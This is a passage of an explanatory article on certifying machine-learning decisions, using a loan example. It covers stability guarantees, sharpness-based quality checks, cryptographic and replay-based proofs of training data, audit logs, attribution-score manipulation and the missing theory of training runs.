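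An applicant can still use a stability guarantee to rule out one kind of challenge. If she suspects that two past loans are mislabeled, a guarantee covering five wrong labels shows that correcting those two would not change the decision, so she would have to challenge it on other grounds.

Quality is harder to certify than stability because it depends on applicants the lender has not seen yet. Tan and colleagues explain that existing mathematical bounds on a network's error on new data are usually too loose to be useful, so they propose certifying a substitute called directional sharpness. A model is sharp if small changes to its parameters make its training loss rise steeply, and sharp models tend to do worse on new data. Their method repeatedly nudges the parameters, using a different small batch of data each time, and measures the sharpness after each nudge. They report that this identified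 overfitted and backdoored models even when test accuracy and older measures of sharpness did not.

The developer can then prove that the measurement is correct without showing anyone the data. But the proof establishes only the measurement's value, which correlates with good decisions across models, so an applicant would learn nothing from it about her own case.

### Proving that the training record is genuine

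An exact sum over training events is only as reliable as the record of the training run. A lender that wanted to hide forty bad loans could train on them, delete them from the record and give the auditor the rest. Methods for preventing this are called proofs of training data.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) reviews earlier approaches. Statistical tests rely on a language model fitting a text slightly too well just after training on it, which leaves signs in saved checkpoints of what the model trained on and in what order. These tests can support a claim that the developer used certain data, but are poor at detecting additional data that the developer did not declare. In another approach, the developer saves the parameters regularly and the auditor repeats randomly chosen parts of the run, which requires a lot of storage and computation.

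A zero-knowledge proof is stricter. The developer first publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the data, which commits the developer to that data without revealing it. The developer then proves mathematically that running the stated procedure on the data with that fingerprint produces the model. A lender would not have to share any past borrower's file. The difficulty is computing time. Tan and colleagues estimate that proving every step of training for VGG-11, an image classifier, would take 118,671 hours, or about 13 and a half years. Proving the model's directional sharpness took 89 minutes.

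*Training Witnesses* combines fingerprints with occasional replay. At each update, a recording program saves short fingerprints of the batch, the optimiser's stored averages, and the parameters before and after the update. It signs each entry and links it to the one before, so nobody can alter an earlier entry without breaking the chain. After the developer commits to an update, a number calculated from the entry determines whether the program repeats that update and compares the results. The developer can't know in advance which updates the program will repeat.

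Liu and Sharma ran the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters and repeated 1% of the updates. This caught nearly all attempts to add, remove or replace enough data to poison a model. They also tried to alter a finished model while keeping its fingerprint the same, and could not do so without damaging the model.

Replaying 1% of updates is less reassuring when the dispute is about a single record. One falsified update has a 1% chance of being replayed. With 100 falsified updates, the chance of replaying at least one is 63%, and with 300 it is 95%. If a lender trained on the forty hidden loans ten times each, always in separate batches, the chance would be about 98%. But a false record used in only one update would probably go undetected, and a single update can sometimes decide a borderline case. The lender could replay more updates, but this would take more computation.

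The fingerprints would be especially useful together with an exact sum. If the lender repeated the run after a complaint, the auditor could compare each update with the signed entries. A match would be good evidence that the sum described the run that produced the model.

*Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (Chen, Liu and Fayek, 2026) introduces FG-Trac, software that keeps a log for each training example. The log records when the model used the example and in what role, along with influence scores calculated with TracIn at selected checkpoints. FG-Trac repeatedly combines the fingerprints of all log entries in pairs until only one remains, then publishes that final fingerprint on a blockchain, a shared public record that is very hard to change. Any later change to the log would produce a different final fingerprint. To check one entry among ten million, an auditor needs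 only about 24 other fingerprints.

A past borrower could use such a log to find out whether the lender had trained on her record and when. However, the fingerprint proves only that the log has not changed since its publication, not that it was complete or that the influence scores were accurate.

| Method | Reported cost | What the auditor still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | From under a second per update for 10 million parameters to an estimated 118,671 hours for VGG-11 | That the data behind the fingerprint is authentic |
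| *Training Witnesses* | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory for 2 billion parameters | That the developer can't forge or alter the recording program |
| FG-Trac | Under 2% more training time for a small image classifier, but 2.5 to 2.9 times as long for two medical models | That the operator did not bypass or suppress the log |

The recording program in *Training Witnesses* runs on the developer's own computers, with its code scrambled to prevent tampering. Liu and Sharma describe this as an engineering compromise and base their formal proof on a stricter, slower form of protection. An outsider with only the finished model can detect undeclared data, but would also need the training data to detect secret omissions.

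No record of training can show that the data was true. If an analyst recorded late payments as defaults, a perfect proof of training would confirm that the lender trained on those wrong labels.

Data suppliers with an interest in the attribution scores can also manipulate them, even when the record of the training run is genuine. Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*, studied training in which several organisations contribute to one model without sharing their data. They found that a single participant could considerably increase its own attribution score, and shift the scores of others, without making the model less accurate or setting off the usual defences. If several banks trained a shared network and divided the income or the blame by attribution score, the scores could be misleading. An auditor should be wary of any certificate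 that uses such a score as its threshold.

### What a theory would have to supply

The guarantees based on voting already extend a little way into the future. If a lender adds three loans to its data and retrains, a decision that withstands five additions will not change, and nobody has to recalculate anything. But a normal month brings thousands of new loans, and a lender may also change its random seeds or settings. To certify decisions across such changes, it would need a theory of training that predicts the score an applicant would get from a new run and gives a reliable limit on the error. If f̂(x) is the predicted score, the theory would have to show that

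$$\Pr_{\text{run}}\left( \left| f_{\text{run}}(x) - \hat f(x) \right| \le \varepsilon \right) \ge 1 - \delta$$

for every applicant x of a stated kind. Suppose the predicted risk is 26%, the cut-off is 22%, ε is three percentage points and δ is 1%. The lender could then certify that at least 99% of new runs would lead to a refusal.

Current theories of learning dynamics don't provide this for realistic networks. Some, like scaling laws, predict averages, and others, like Ren's formula, predict the effects of single updates.

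A lender with a small network can partly certify a decision without any theory. If the lender trains the network 59 times with different random seeds and every run declines the applicant, the lender can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of runs would approve her. Lowering that share to 1% would take 299 runs. A useful theory would have to give a similar assurance with far less computation.

Future applicants are a harder problem. The lender could test a prediction method on 299 randomly chosen people, and if the error was always below ε, it could be 95% confident that the same was true for at least 99% of the population they were drawn from. But a new applicant might be one of the exceptions, and people with unusual histories are probably more likely to be. The test results would also become unreliable if different kinds of people started applying. A proven limit on the error for every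 applicant of a stated kind would avoid both problems.

The closest existing result comes from the theory of very wide networks. Mohgaonkar and colleagues used the known formula for training in the lazy regime to calculate exactly how many labels can be wrong without changing a decision. For networks of ordinary width, they had to use Sosnin and colleagues' looser bounds. A lender's network has a finite width and probably learns features. Before the exact calculation could certify one of its decisions, someone would have to prove how far its scores can differ from those of an infinitely wide network, including for future applicants.
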